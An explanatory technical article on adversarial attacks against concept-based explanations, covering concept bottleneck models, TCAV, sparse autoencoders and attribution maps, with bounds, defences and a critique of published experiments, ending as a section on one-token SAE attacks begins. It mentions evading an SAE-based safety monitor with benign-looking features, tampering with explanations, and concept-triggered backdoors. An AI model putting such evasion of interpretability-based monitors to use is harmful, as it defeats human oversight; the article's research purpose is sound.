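# Concept-based explanations under adversarial attack: how far they can be manipulated and whether they can detect attacks

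## Concept-based explanations and the ways they can be attacked

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine learning model's output in terms of properties that a person can name. For example, an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, might label a photograph "blue jay". One common way to explain the label is an attribution map, which gives every pixel an importance score and usually appears as a heat map over the picture. The map may highlight the bird's wing, but it doesn't show whether the wing's colour, shape or barring mattered. A concept-based explanation instead lists concepts such as "blue wing" and "crest", with a number for how strongly each is present or how much it affected the label.

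Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, add two criticisms of pixel maps. Each map covers a single picture, so anyone who wants to know what a model looks for in blue jays generally has to compare many maps by eye. Users also can't choose what a map is about.

Concepts can come from several sources, each of which gives an attacker a different target. A concept bottleneck model has them built in, TCAV takes them from examples that the user collects, and a sparse autoencoder finds features that someone names afterwards.

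### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes its label in two steps:

y = f(g(x))

Here x is the picture, g turns it into a list of concept scores, and f computes the label y only from those scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks. One of the paper's models identified birds, using 11,788 photographs of 200 species with 112 yes-or-no attributes for features such as wing colour and beak shape. In that model, g was a large image network and f was a single linear layer. Given the blue jay, g produces 112 scores, ideally with a high one for "blue wing", and f computes a weighted sum of them for each species. A person who thinks a score is wrong can overwrite it and see whether the label changes.

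How the two parts are trained affects the model's accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained g and f jointly in their most accurate bird model, using a loss that added label errors and concept errors together. This model mislabelled 19.9% of test pictures, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Two other versions, in which g learned from the concept labels alone, mislabelled about 24%. Joint training improves accuracy because the labelling task can change the concepts that g learns.

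The bottleneck makes the label depend on the score called "blue wing", but nothing in the equation makes that score depend on the wing. Koh and colleagues cleaned up their noisy attribute labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. A network can do well on such labels by recognising the species first and then producing the attributes that go with it. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a study consistent with this, in which CBMs still reported a concept after a mask had covered the part of the image that contained it.

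Human annotation is expensive, so many newer CBMs get their concept labels from large language models or from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) warns that these labels can be unreliable for individual images. Some concept scores are therefore wrong even without an attack, and experiments on attacks have to allow for that.

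### Testing with concept activation vectors

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) needs no change to the model. The user collects pictures that show a concept, such as blue feathers, and a second set of random pictures. Kim and colleagues found 30 images from a search engine sufficient in some of their tests. The network processes both sets, and for each picture x the user records the activations h(x), the numbers that the units of one layer put out. Each picture is then a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and a linear classifier finds a hyperplane, a flat boundary, that separates the blue-feather points from the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is perpendicular to this hyperplane and points to the side where the concept lies.

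The next step measures what the concept does to a class. Let s be the network's score for "blue jay", seen as a function of the activations. The sensitivity of that score to the concept, for picture x, is

S(x) = ∇s(h(x)) · v

The gradient ∇s measures how fast the score changes with each activation, and its dot product with v gives S, the rate of change along the concept direction. If S is positive for the blue jay photograph, a small step towards "blue feathers" inside the network would raise the "blue jay" score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive, so 80 positive values in 100 blue jay photographs give 0.8. The size of S doesn't affect the TCAV score, so a picture with a barely positive S counts as much as one with a strongly positive S.

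Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained each CAV, typically 500 times, against fresh random pictures and kept a concept only if its TCAV scores differed significantly from 0.5. This test filters out meaningless concepts but does little against an example set that someone has doctored to give the same wrong answer every time.

Reading concepts out of a network that wasn't trained to learn them is also less accurate than using a concept bottleneck. On the bird data, Koh and colleagues found an average concept error of 0.09 for linear classifiers on an ordinary network's activations and 0.03 for the bottleneck. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) make a harsher criticism in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, arguing that TCAV shows only correlation and cannot establish that a concept drives a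 decision. That seems a little unfair, since S does measure how the class score responds to a change in the activations. The weak point is the vector v, which may not isolate the concept. If most of the blue-feather pictures also show sky, v points partly towards sky, and S measures the response to feathers and sky together.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations of the first as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one input. In the notation of Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoding and the reconstruction are

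z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where h is the vector of activations, the W and b terms are learned weights and offsets, and φ is a function that leaves few entries active, for instance by setting all negative values to zero or by keeping only the largest k. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction ĥ and penalises activity in z. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. People look at the inputs that activate a feature most and give it a name.

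Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on a layer of CLIP and tested it on a photograph of a blue jay. They selected the wing, found a feature whose most strongly activating images all showed blue feathers, and lowered its value. To preserve everything else, they decoded the edited features, added back the part of h that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and passed the result to the classifier. The label changed from "blue jay" to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue. This demonstrates cause and effect, but the researchers found their examples by hand and gave no success rate over many birds.

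The names given to features are a weak point of these explanations. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared the usual measures of how interpretable image SAE features are with a test of their own. A language model guesses what a feature stands for from captions of image patches, and a language model then uses that guess to predict how strongly the feature responds to other patches. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. The usual measures correlated neither with this score nor with one another, so no single automatic measure can yet confirm that a feature called "blue feathers" deserves its name.

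### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model's prediction or explanation wrong. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, it usually limits how much each pixel value may change. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label a model gave an ImageNet picture with ε = 0.007, too little for a person to notice.

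One explanation for why adversarial attacks work is that tiny changes to many inputs add up. If a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs with weights of average size m, and the attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so the sum can change a lot even when ε is tiny. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its effects mostly cancel. A model or an explanation that is robust to noise may therefore still be vulnerable to an attack.

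The experiments repeatedly use two methods to find perturbations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, x + ε · sign(∇L), where L is a loss that measures how wrong the output is and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents as the stronger, multi-step version, repeats smaller steps and moves the picture back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Both methods can also attack a concept instead of the label, using the concept's score (for example, the score for "blue wing") as L.

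Because text has no pixels to change slightly, researchers limit attacks on language models by the number of edits. Li and colleagues allowed their attacks to replace or append one token, which is a word or piece of a word.

Both gradient methods assume a white-box attacker, one who has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs, or build the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers, which Goodfellow and colleagues report it often does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses this distinction to classify attacks on a model's inputs. When concepts are used to detect attacks, it also matters whether the attacker knows that the detector exists and how it works.

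### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can touch

The familiar attack changes the label, so that a blue jay is classified as a nutcracker, regardless of what happens to the concepts. A concept-changing attack keeps the label and changes the explanation. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) formulates this as finding the perturbation δ that makes the concepts of x + δ differ as much as possible from those of x, while changing no pixel by more than ε and keeping the label the same. The paper distinguishes erasure, which pushes a concept such as "blue wing" below the threshold at which it counts as present, from introduction, which raises an absent concept such as "red breast" above it. Confounding does both at once. These attacks are harmless when the image shows a bird, but the paper also describes a knee x-ray whose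 severity grade stays the same while the score for bone spurs jumps, which could lead to surgery for a problem the patient does not have.

An attacker may also want a wrong label with concepts that look normal. Whether they look normal depends on whether the person checking compares them with the image or with the label. Suppose a model labels an image of a blue jay "Clark's nutcracker". If the concepts still describe a blue jay, they match the image but not the label. If they describe a nutcracker, they match the label, and only someone who looks at the image will notice the error. In a CBM, the attacker cannot change the label without changing the concept scores. But f often uses the exact scores, while a person sees only "present" or "absent", so many small shifts that cross no threshold may add up to a new label. TCAV and SAEs do not constrain the attacker in this way, because the label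 is not computed from the explanation.

Attackers also differ in what they can change. In most experiments, they can change the input. With TCAV, they may be able to change the example pictures that define a concept, and with an SAE, the pictures people use to name a feature. In a CBM, the annotations that define the concepts are part of the training data, so tampering with them also changes the model. An attacker with access to the model or its training data can do more. Sinha and Zhang describe a backdoor for CBMs, a hidden rule that steers the model to a label of the attacker's choice when a trigger, in this case a particular set of concept values, is present.

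The aims and the points of access combine as follows.

| What the attacker touches | Change the label | Change the concepts, keep the label | Change the label, keep the concepts looking normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | Do the concepts move when the label does? | Does the explanation of a correct label still describe the picture? | Can an attack get past a monitor that reads concepts? |
| The examples that define a concept | None: the finished model never uses them | Can whoever supplies the examples decide what the explanation shows? | Can doctored examples cover for an attack on the input? |
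| The model or its training data | Does a concept layer make a backdoor easier or harder to plant? | Can two models give the same labels and different explanations? | Can a backdoor change the label and leave no trace in the concepts? |

Li and colleagues borrow a distinction between co-operative settings, where the provider and reader of an explanation want the same thing, and adversarial ones, where their goals conflict. The attacker can be the company that owns the model, which has a motive to tamper with the explanation if the model relies on something it should not. Li and colleagues also mention an outside attacker, a user who writes a prompt so that its SAE features look benign and a safety monitor built on them lets it through.

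The two main questions are whether anyone can trust a concept explanation when someone may be attacking it, and whether the concepts can reveal an attack in progress. An unfavorable answer to one does not settle the other. If a tiny perturbation scrambles the concepts, they are an unreliable description of what the image shows, but the scrambling might help detect the attack, at least until an attacker learns to change the label without causing it.

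## Why concepts can change while the prediction does not

In a concept bottleneck model, many different lists of concept scores lead to the same label, so an attacker has some freedom to change the concepts while keeping the label. When the step from concepts to label is linear, a little algebra shows how much freedom the attacker has.

### Counting the free directions

Suppose the model has K concepts and C classes. The linear step f gives each class k a score

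s_k = w_k · c + b_k

where c is the list of K concept scores, w_k holds the weights of class k, and b_k is an offset. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Adding the same amount to every class score changes neither the label nor the probabilities that models usually compute from the scores, so only the differences between scores matter.

Now shift the concepts by δ. The difference between class k and class 1 changes by (w_k − w_1) · δ. If this is zero for all C − 1 other classes, then every difference stays the same, because the difference between any two classes follows from their differences with class 1. The attacker therefore has C − 1 linear equations to satisfy and K numbers to choose. Each equation removes at most one independent direction, which leaves at least

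K − (C − 1)

directions in which the concepts can move with no effect on the output.

The bird model in Sridhar (2026), *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, has 312 concepts and 15 species, so at least 298 directions are free. Koh and colleagues' bird model has 112 concepts and 200 species, which gives 199 equations for 112 unknowns, so the counts alone do not guarantee a free direction.

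A free direction usually mixes many concepts, while an attacker may want to change only one. This is a small obstacle when 298 of 312 directions are free. On average, projecting a concept's axis onto the free directions keeps 298/312, or about 96%, of its squared length. For a concept with this average value, the attacker can raise the score by 0.5 and cancel the effect on the output with changes to the other 311 scores whose combined length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is only about 0.11. The main complication is that concept scores usually have to stay between 0 and 1, so a score already at 0 or 1 can move only one way.

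If f isn't linear, Sridhar replaces the weights with the gradients of the class scores at the current concept list. The same count then holds only for small steps.

Even when a model has more classes than concepts, an attacker can still change the concepts somewhat without changing the label. The label stays the same as long as the predicted class has the highest score, even if the differences between scores change. The predicted class usually starts with a lead over the other classes, called the margin, which limits how far the concepts can move in directions that affect the output.

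### The smallest shift that changes the label

Let y be the current label and t a rival class. The margin between them is

m = (w_y − w_t) · c + b_y − b_t

After a shift δ, the margin is m − (w_t − w_y) · δ, so the rival draws level when (w_t − w_y) · δ equals m. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. Writing ‖·‖ for length, any shift that lets t catch up must therefore satisfy

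‖δ‖ ≥ m / ‖w_t − w_y‖

The two sides are equal when δ points in the direction of w_t − w_y. The smallest value over all rival labels is the distance from the current concept list to the nearest point where the label changes.

Sridhar uses this formula to measure how easily a concept shift can change a label, and bases a training defence called SPECTRA on it. However, the paper's main algorithm returns a different solution, which puts the target class just ahead of all the other classes and ties them with each other. Changing the label doesn't require that tie, so the resulting shift is generally longer than necessary. The formula also places no limit on the concept scores. With 312 scores between 0 and 1, no two lists can be further apart than √312, or about 17.7, so any larger value describes an impossible shift.

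A small example shows how the concepts and the label can come apart. Take a model with two classes, "blue jay" and "Clark's nutcracker", and three concepts, "blue wing", "crest" and "red breast". Its score is the blue jay's lead over the nutcracker, with weights (2, 1, 0.1) and an offset of −1. The third weight is small because neither bird has a red breast. A photograph of a blue jay gives the concepts (0.9, 0.8, 0.2), so the score is

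2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 − 1 = 1.62

The label is "blue jay" as long as the score is positive. A person reading the explanation sees a concept as present if its score is at least 0.5.

| Concept list | Blue wing | Crest | Red breast | Score | Length of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.62 | 0 |
| One statement flips, score unchanged | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.70 |
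| Two statements flip | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.19 | 0.86 |
| All three statements flip | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Nearest change of label | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.72 |

In the third row, the explanation describes a bird with a blue wing, no crest and a red breast, yet the model still predicts "blue jay". In the fourth row, all three statements are reversed. Flipping one statement takes a shift of only 0.3, for example by lowering "crest" from 0.8 to just under 0.5. Flipping the label takes a shift of at least 1.62 / √(2² + 1² + 0.1²), or about 0.72. The shift of 0.86 that flips two statements is longer than this minimum but leaves the label unchanged, because the direction of the shift also matters.

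With these numbers, an attacker can change concepts more easily than the label, but other numbers would make the label easier to change. Suppose a model has 112 concepts, the weights of two classes differ by 0.5 on each of them, and the margin is 2. The weight difference has length 0.5 × √112, or about 5.3, so a shift of length 0.38 changes the label. Spread evenly, this shift moves each concept by less than 0.04, and no statement flips unless its score was already very close to 0.5. Whether the concepts or the label change first depends on how far the scores are from their thresholds, how large the margin is, and how many concepts the label draws on.

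### From concepts back to pixels

The attacker can't normally edit the concept scores. They can only edit the picture and let g, the network that predicts the concepts, do the rest. A Lipschitz constant L for g is a number such that moving the picture by some distance never moves the concept list by more than L times that distance. If a pixel change δ_x produces a concept shift δ_c, then ‖δ_c‖ ≤ L‖δ_x‖, and so

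‖δ_x‖ ≥ ‖δ_c‖ / L

With L = 10, a pixel change must have length at least 0.03 to flip one statement in the example and at least 0.072 to flip the label.

This is the minimum change to the image that an attacker needs, but the shift they want may be impossible with a change of any size. If g computes "blue wing" and "blue back" from the same internal signal, no change to the image will raise one and lower the other. The constant L also describes the direction in which g is most sensitive, so a shift in another direction may require a much larger change to the image.

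Sridhar makes a stronger claim that doesn't follow, namely that a longer concept shift always takes a larger pixel change than a shorter one, by at least the difference in their lengths divided by L. If a picture has two pixels and g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 10x₂), then L = 10. The concept shift (0, 2) requires a pixel change of 0.2, while the shorter shift (1, 0) requires a change of 1. A defence that lengthens the concept shift needed for an attack may therefore leave the required pixel change the same, or even reduce it.

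Near a given picture, g behaves roughly like a linear map from pixels to concepts. A picture has roughly 150,000 input values, far more than the 112 or 312 concepts in the bird models. Unless one concept's response to the pixels is an exact combination of the others' responses, changing the pixels can produce any sufficiently small shift in the concepts. Only experiments on trained networks can show how large the pixel change has to be. Sinha and colleagues found that small changes could erase more than half of the targeted concepts in ordinary bird models.

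They attribute this to gaps in the training data. Photographs of birds with black wings, for instance, don't cover every combination of size and shape, so an attacker can move a picture into a region where g was never trained to give the right answer. A theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) makes this more plausible. It shows that a function fixed on a lower-dimensional surface, such as the one near which real pictures lie, can be extended to the whole space with any slope in the directions that lead off the surface. Correct concept scores on real pictures therefore don't determine how the scores respond to small steps away from those pictures. However, the theorem shows only that badly behaved extensions exist, not that ordinary training produces them.

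### The same problem in attribution maps

Researchers first studied this kind of attack on attribution maps. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for perturbations that change the map as much as possible while keeping the predicted label and changing no pixel by more than a fixed limit. One attack lowers the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass, and a third draws the map to a region the attacker has picked. In one example, a network correctly labels a picture "trailer truck" before and after the attack, but the map shifts to a cloud above the truck.

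They tested the first two attacks on 512 ImageNet pictures with three ways of computing the map. Both attacks changed the maps much more than random noise did, without changing any labels or much affecting the model's confidence. But even random noise, with a change of 8 per pixel, left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence of a successful attack. Displacement of the map is better evidence, because noise left the map's overall shape largely intact and the attacks did not.

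The simplest attribution map is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. In a linear model, s = w · x, this gradient is w for every picture, so no perturbation can change the map. An attack therefore needs a non-linear model, and Ghorbani and colleagues give s = q(w · x), a weighted sum followed by a non-linear function q, as the simplest vulnerable one. But its gradient is always a multiple of w, so a perturbation can scale the whole map but can't change the importance of one pixel relative to another, which is what the experiments measured. To change relative importance, a perturbation needs a model that combines at least two such units, so that it can increase one unit's contribution to the gradient and decrease the other's.

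Suppose a model gives a two-pixel image the score s = (x₁² + x₂²) / 2, whose gradient is (x₁, x₂). At the point (1, 0), the gradient puts all the importance on the first pixel, and at (0, 1) it puts all of it on the second. Both points have a score of 0.5, as does every point on the circular arc between them. An attacker can therefore move the input along this arc, rotating the explanation by 90 degrees without changing the output.

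Real networks also seem to have directions that affect the explanation much more than the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset and measured the angle between the direction that changes the map fastest and the direction that changes the prediction fastest. They concluded that the two directions can be perpendicular.

### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose what the new map looks like. Their attack adjusts the picture x′ to minimise

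‖map(x′) − target‖² + γ‖output(x′) − output(x)‖²

where γ sets how much weight the attack puts on keeping the output the same. They made a picture of a dog produce the map of a cat, and another picture produce a map that spelled out a message saying that someone had manipulated it. For each of six kinds of map, they attacked 100 ImageNet pictures on VGG-16, a standard image network. The changes were barely visible, all labels stayed the same, and the whole list of class probabilities typically moved by only about 0.001.

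Their explanation of why this works generalises the walk around the circle. The pictures that share a given score form a surface, as points at the same altitude form a contour line. An attacker who keeps the score constant moves along this surface. The gradient is always perpendicular to the surface, so the map can change direction only as fast as the surface bends. A walk of 0.157 turns the gradient by less than one degree on a circle of radius 10, but by 90 degrees on a circle of radius 0.1. Small perturbations can therefore change the map drastically where the surface is sharply curved.

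To turn this into a bound, Dombrowski and colleagues scale the gradient to length 1 and call the result n. For two pictures p and p₀ with the same score, they prove that

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀)

Here λ_max is the greatest curvature of the surface near the two pictures, and d is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface. The number β describes how sharply the network's units switch on, and C depends on the network's weights and on how small the network's gradient can get.

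The proof has four steps:

1. Bound the network's second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes. They are at most β times a constant computed from the weights.
2. Express the bending of the surface through these second derivatives. It equals their effect along the surface divided by the length of the gradient.
3. Assume that the gradient never gets shorter than some fixed length. The sharpest curvature is then at most βC.
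4. Follow the shortest path from one picture to the other and add up the turns. The total can't exceed the sharpest curvature times the length of the path.

The role of β explains why ordinary networks have a problem. Most of them use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones as they are. This creates a kink at zero, where the curvature is infinite and the bound becomes useless. Replacing ReLU with the softplus function,

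softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

rounds off the kink. A large β gives almost the same function as ReLU, and a small β gives a gentle bend.

The bound is only an upper limit, so high curvature somewhere near the picture doesn't prove that an attacker can exploit it. The bound is also uninformative once βC · d exceeds 2, because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. The attacks provide the evidence that real maps move, and the geometry offers a reason.

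The proposed remedy, which follows from the formula, is to keep the original network for the prediction and compute the explanation on a copy with softplus units and a β of around 1. Lowering β brought back the original map on manipulated pictures. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the smoothing and targeted the smoothed map. In 100 attempts per method, the manipulated maps generally resembled the target less than without smoothing, although the attackers had changed the pictures by as much or more. SmoothGrad, which averages the map over many noisy copies of the picture, worked about as well but needed 10 to 50 times as much computation. The drawback of smoothing is that the explanation describes the copy and not the network that made the prediction. At small β, the gradient maps even began to look like those of other explanation methods.

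Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the remedy during training, so that the same network makes the prediction and produces the map. They also found a simpler bound that holds even if the output changes a little. The gradient can't change by more than the largest size of the second derivatives times the length of the path. They kept the second derivatives small by using softplus units and penalizing both large weights and the second derivatives. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between gradient maps before and after a perturbation rose from 0.32 to 0.73, but the perturbations were random noise rather than attacks.

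Some defences work on curvature, but the method in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) instead widens the gaps between the importance scores of different features, so that a larger change is needed to alter their ranking. A margin protects a label in much the same way.

### What carries over to concepts

TCAV scores depend on a gradient, so the curvature argument applies to them with small changes. Kim and colleagues scale the concept activation vector v to length 1. If an attacker changes x to x′ and v stays fixed, the 2020 bound therefore limits the change in the sensitivity S(x) = ∇s(h(x)) · v:

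|S(x′) − S(x)| ≤ H · ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

where H is the largest size of the second derivatives of the class score with respect to the activations. Smoothing the part of the network above the chosen layer lowers H and should make S harder to move. If that part is linear, as it often is after the last hidden layer, H is zero and S is the same for every picture. An attack on the input then can't change it, just as it can't change the map of a linear model.

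The TCAV score counts only the sign of S, which depends on the angle between the gradient and v. At 80 degrees S is positive, and a turn of just over 10 degrees in the right direction makes it negative. At 30 degrees the gradient has to turn by more than 60 degrees. Pictures whose S is close to zero are therefore the easiest targets. But the score covers a whole class, so flipping the sign for one picture out of 100 changes it by only 0.01. To lower the score from 0.8 to 0.5, the attacker has to flip the sign for 30 of the 100 pictures.

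Smoothing does not change v, the other factor in the product. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) points out that S may depend strongly on how the user computes v and on the rather arbitrary choice of images without the concept. Changing v can reverse the sign of S even in a linear network.

The curvature argument mostly does not apply to concept bottleneck models, because their explanations are concept scores, not gradients. If g and f are both linear, there is no curvature, and an attack cannot change the gradient map of any class score. But the concept scores still change with the picture, and tiny pixel changes can add up in a concept score just as they do in a class score. The slope of g, which L measures, limits this attack, and smoothing the network's kinks does not necessarily reduce that slope. Lowering L helps only if the scores stay equally far from their thresholds. For example,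 halving every score and every threshold would halve L without making the scores any harder to attack. The same reasoning applies to sparse autoencoder features, which are also values.

The two kinds of explanation also differ in whether a successful attack makes them false. Ghorbani and colleagues note that a manipulated gradient map is still correct, in the sense that it accurately shows which pixels the network is sensitive to in the new picture. The same is true of TCAV, whose S is a true rate of change at whatever point the attacker has chosen, but a bottleneck that outputs "no crest" for a blue jay whose crest is plainly visible is wrong about the picture.

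## Experiments that change the concepts and keep the output

Linear algebra shows that a concept list can change while the label stays the same. Two groups have measured how easily an attacker can cause this in a trained model. Sinha and colleagues changed the pixels of pictures that CBMs had labelled correctly, and Li and colleagues changed single tokens in texts and examined the SAE features of language models.

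The two attacks keep the output the same in different ways. Sinha and colleagues made keeping the label part of the attack's objective, while Li and colleagues put no condition on the output and checked afterwards whether the language model still understood the text.

### Pixel attacks on concept bottleneck models

Sinha and colleagues published their study at the AAAI conference in 2023. Sinha and Zhang, who are both also authors of the study, call it the first to attack CBMs through their input. The attacker's problem is to

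maximise G(x, x + δ)

subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and label(x + δ) = label(x)

where G counts the concepts that the attack erases, the concepts that it introduces or, for confounding, both.

A count changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The attack therefore maximises αP + βD, where P rewards keeping the original label, D rewards moving the concept scores in the desired direction, and α and β are weights. The search stops if the label changes.

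The experiments used three datasets. ConceptMNIST consists of handwritten digits with 12 concepts. Ten identify the digit ("is a 7"), and the other two record whether its printed form has curved or straight lines. The second dataset is the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. The third contains knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, with a severity grade and ten medical concepts such as the spacing between the bones. These concepts are continuous, so a concept counted as erased if its score changed by more than 2. The X-ray experiments left out the introduction test because every concept is always present to some degree.

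For each dataset, Sinha and colleagues drew 500 random test pictures and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. They skipped pictures for which the model predicted the wrong label or predicted the concepts poorly (at most 60% correct, or an error of at least 0.6 on the X-rays). This keeps the model's own mistakes from counting as successes for the attack. But the results apply only to pictures that the model handles fairly well, and they don't report how many of the 500 remained. Two models that make different mistakes are also tested on slightly different pictures.

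The table compares joint training, in which g and f learn together, with sequential training, in which g learns the concepts first and f then learns to compute labels from them. It leaves out the models trained with the paper's own defence, Robust Concept Learning. The last column gives results for a baseline attack that ignores the concept scores, applied to the joint model.

| Attack and measure | Data | Joint | Sequential | Baseline |
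|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: targeted concepts removed | Digits | 67% | 44% | 4% |
| | Birds | 66% | 56% | 1% |
| | X-rays | 62% | 54% | 0% |
| Introduction: new concepts, relative to the original number | Digits | 114% | 71% | 53% |
| | Birds | 33% | 30% | 8% |
| Confounding: overlap of concept lists before and after | Digits | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| | Birds | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Confounding: average change in concept scores | X-rays | 0.57 | 1.06 | 0.21 |

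The overlap is the number of concepts in both lists divided by the number in at least one. A value of 1 means the lists contain the same concepts.

The erasure attack on birds targeted each concept separately, with a new perturbation each time, so the 66% figure does not mean that one perturbation removed two thirds of a bird's concepts. Confounding is a better test of how badly one perturbation can damage the whole list. On birds, it left 31% of the original concepts in place and added false ones equal to 13% of the original number. A bird with 20 concepts would lose about 14 and gain two or three false ones.

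#### How small the changes were

The limit on pixel changes for birds was 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is nearly 30 times the 0.007 that Goodfellow and colleagues used to change an ImageNet label, and a change that used the whole limit would probably be visible. The limits for digits and X-rays were 30 and 10, presumably on a scale from 0 to 255, which would make them about 0.12 and 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale. The X-ray result is therefore the best evidence that small changes are enough.

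The actual size of the changes is uncertain, however. According to the appendix, the erasure attack took at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001, so it could not have changed any pixel by more than 0.1. Yet erasure on birds rose from 65% at a limit of 0.2 to 99% at a limit of 0.4. Raising the limit could not have had this effect if the changes never exceeded 0.1, so the researchers must have used other settings for at least some of the results.

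The paper also doesn't report how often the label stayed the same. In the printed algorithm for introduction and confounding, the search stops when a step changes the label but doesn't undo that step, so some final pictures may have a new label. For X-rays, the model predicts the grade as a continuous number, which almost any perturbation will change a little. The objective penalises such changes, but the paper gives no limit on how much the grade may change.

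These problems cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the basic finding. All three attacks changed the concepts far more than the baseline did, on every dataset and with both kinds of training.

#### Whether joint training makes concepts easier to attack

Sinha and colleagues conclude that jointly trained concepts are less robust. They explain that a concept learned together with the label is more likely to be spuriously correlated with it. For example, a jointly trained model's score for "black wing" may depend partly on other signs that the bird is a crow. An attacker can then lower the score without changing the evidence for a black wing.

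The results only partly support this conclusion. The difference in erasure is large for digits but 10 percentage points for birds and 8 for X-rays, with reported variation of up to 7 points. Introduction and confounding worked about equally well on both bird models. In the confounding test on X-rays, the sequential model's concepts moved almost twice as far as the joint model's.

The difference may also have other causes. On birds, the joint model was trained with a weight of only 0.001 on concept errors, and it got 13% of the concepts wrong, compared with 7% for the sequential model. When training puts so little weight on the concepts, more of their scores probably end up close to their thresholds, where a small push is enough to change the predicted concept.

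On digits, both models got 3% of the concepts wrong, so accuracy can't explain the gap, but the same-label condition might. Most digits have two present concepts. A 7, for instance, has "is a 7" and "straight lines", and an attack that removes only the second scores 50%. If f relies heavily on "is a 7", the attack can't remove that concept without changing the label. The sequential model's 44% may therefore reflect the same-label condition rather than concept scores that are hard to change. The joint model's 67% is too high for an attack that removes only the line concepts, so in many cases the model must have kept the label 7 while its score for "is a 7" fell below the threshold.

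#### What the baseline measures

The baseline, which Sinha and colleagues call the standard adversarial attack, removed only 4%, 1% and 0% of the targeted concepts. Given the settings, these results don't support the conclusion that ordinary label-changing attacks leave concepts unchanged.

In the main text, β is the weight of the prediction, and the baseline sets it to 0. That attack would ignore the label and target the concepts, so it should remove more concepts, not fewer. In the appendix, β is the weight of D, the concept term. Setting it to 0 leaves only P, which fits the low numbers and the paper's statement that the baseline doesn't use the concept scores.

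But the paper is also inconsistent about P. The text and the algorithms describe an attack that raises the score of the original label, which would make the model more confident in its original answer. The formula for P has a minus sign, so maximising it would lower that score, as a standard attack does. Even then, the search would stop as soon as the label changed, so neither version of the baseline can show what happens to concepts in a strong label-changing attack.

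The baseline's effect also varies between tests. It removed 1% of the targeted bird concepts in the erasure test and 23% of the original concepts in the introduction test, which allowed five times as many steps. The longer search is the most likely reason, since the baseline has the concept term switched off.

#### What a false concept could cost

In the paper's knee X-ray example, the attack sharply raises the score for bone spurs but leaves the severity grade unchanged. A doctor who uses only the grade would not be affected. One who uses the concepts to choose a treatment might prescribe expensive drugs or operate, and could not tell from the grade that the concepts had been changed.

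A CBM lets the doctor overwrite a wrong concept score, but this could make the grade less accurate. Suppose an attack raised the score for bone spurs and lowered the score for joint narrowing to keep the grade the same. If the doctor corrects only the bone spur score, the model computes a grade that is too low because the narrowing score is still wrong. The doctor would have to find and correct both errors. This example is hypothetical, as the researchers did not test how doctors respond to such explanations.

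### One-token attacks on sparse autoencoders

In *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested whether tiny changes to a text can change a language model's SAE features. This was the first version of a paper they published under a new title at the EACL conference in March 2026.

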